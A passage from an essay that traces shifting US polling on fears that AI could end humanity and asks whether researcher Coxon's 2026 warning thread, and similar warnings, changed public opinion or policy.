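The share of Americans who were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race fell from 46% in 2023 to 37% in March 2025, then rose to 43% that June (YouGov, 2025). If the 2023 warnings frightened people, some of that fear wore off within two years.

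By September 2026, liberals were more likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending humanity. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this worry had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives had gone from 45% to 44%. People who prefer quiet work are right to be concerned about this divide. But in a poll taken the week after Coxon's thread, 44% of respondents on the right wanted a pause and 40% wanted development to continue, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). On the left, 58% wanted a pause.

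How much people cared probably changed most. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that in early June 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, yet only 6% put AI among their top two issues. In an exit poll that November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The 6% and 56% aren't directly comparable, since choosing two issues from a long list is much more demanding than rating one, and some of the voters in the exit poll were also thinking about their electricity bills. Still, a candidate who read both polls would probably decide that she needed a policy on AI.

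No pollster seems to have asked the same question just before and just after 8 September, so nobody can say how many minds Coxon changed. If most people already agreed with him but weren't acting on it, he could have had an effect without changing many minds.

### Were researchers right that nobody would listen?

A researcher who says that nobody will listen may mean that the public won't notice, that powerful people won't respond, or that the race won't slow down. In Coxon's case, the first forecast would have been badly wrong. The second would have been mostly wrong about company leaders and legislators, but right about Trump. The third has been nearly right so far, since the only signs of a slowdown are one shelved model and some promises.

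Coxon is also an exception. Several researchers left frontier companies in 2026 with similar messages, and most reached a tiny fraction of his audience. Historians remember the Russell–Einstein Manifesto but not the hundreds of petitions that achieved nothing. So an ordinary researcher is probably right to expect that her own post will have no noticeable effect, even if she would be wrong to expect the same of all warnings together.

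It also takes time to see what a warning has done. Eight years passed between the manifesto and the test ban treaty, and Coxon's thread is only three months old. Three months after the manifesto came out in 1955, it had led to some newspaper articles and no change in policy. But a researcher who thinks superintelligence may be only a few years away has reason to worry that a treaty in 2034 could come too late.

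The people who spoke up were poor at predicting any of this. MIRI expected less interest in 2023 than it found, and Coxon didn't foresee what his thread would start. Researchers who are confident that nobody will listen therefore have reason to doubt their own predictions.
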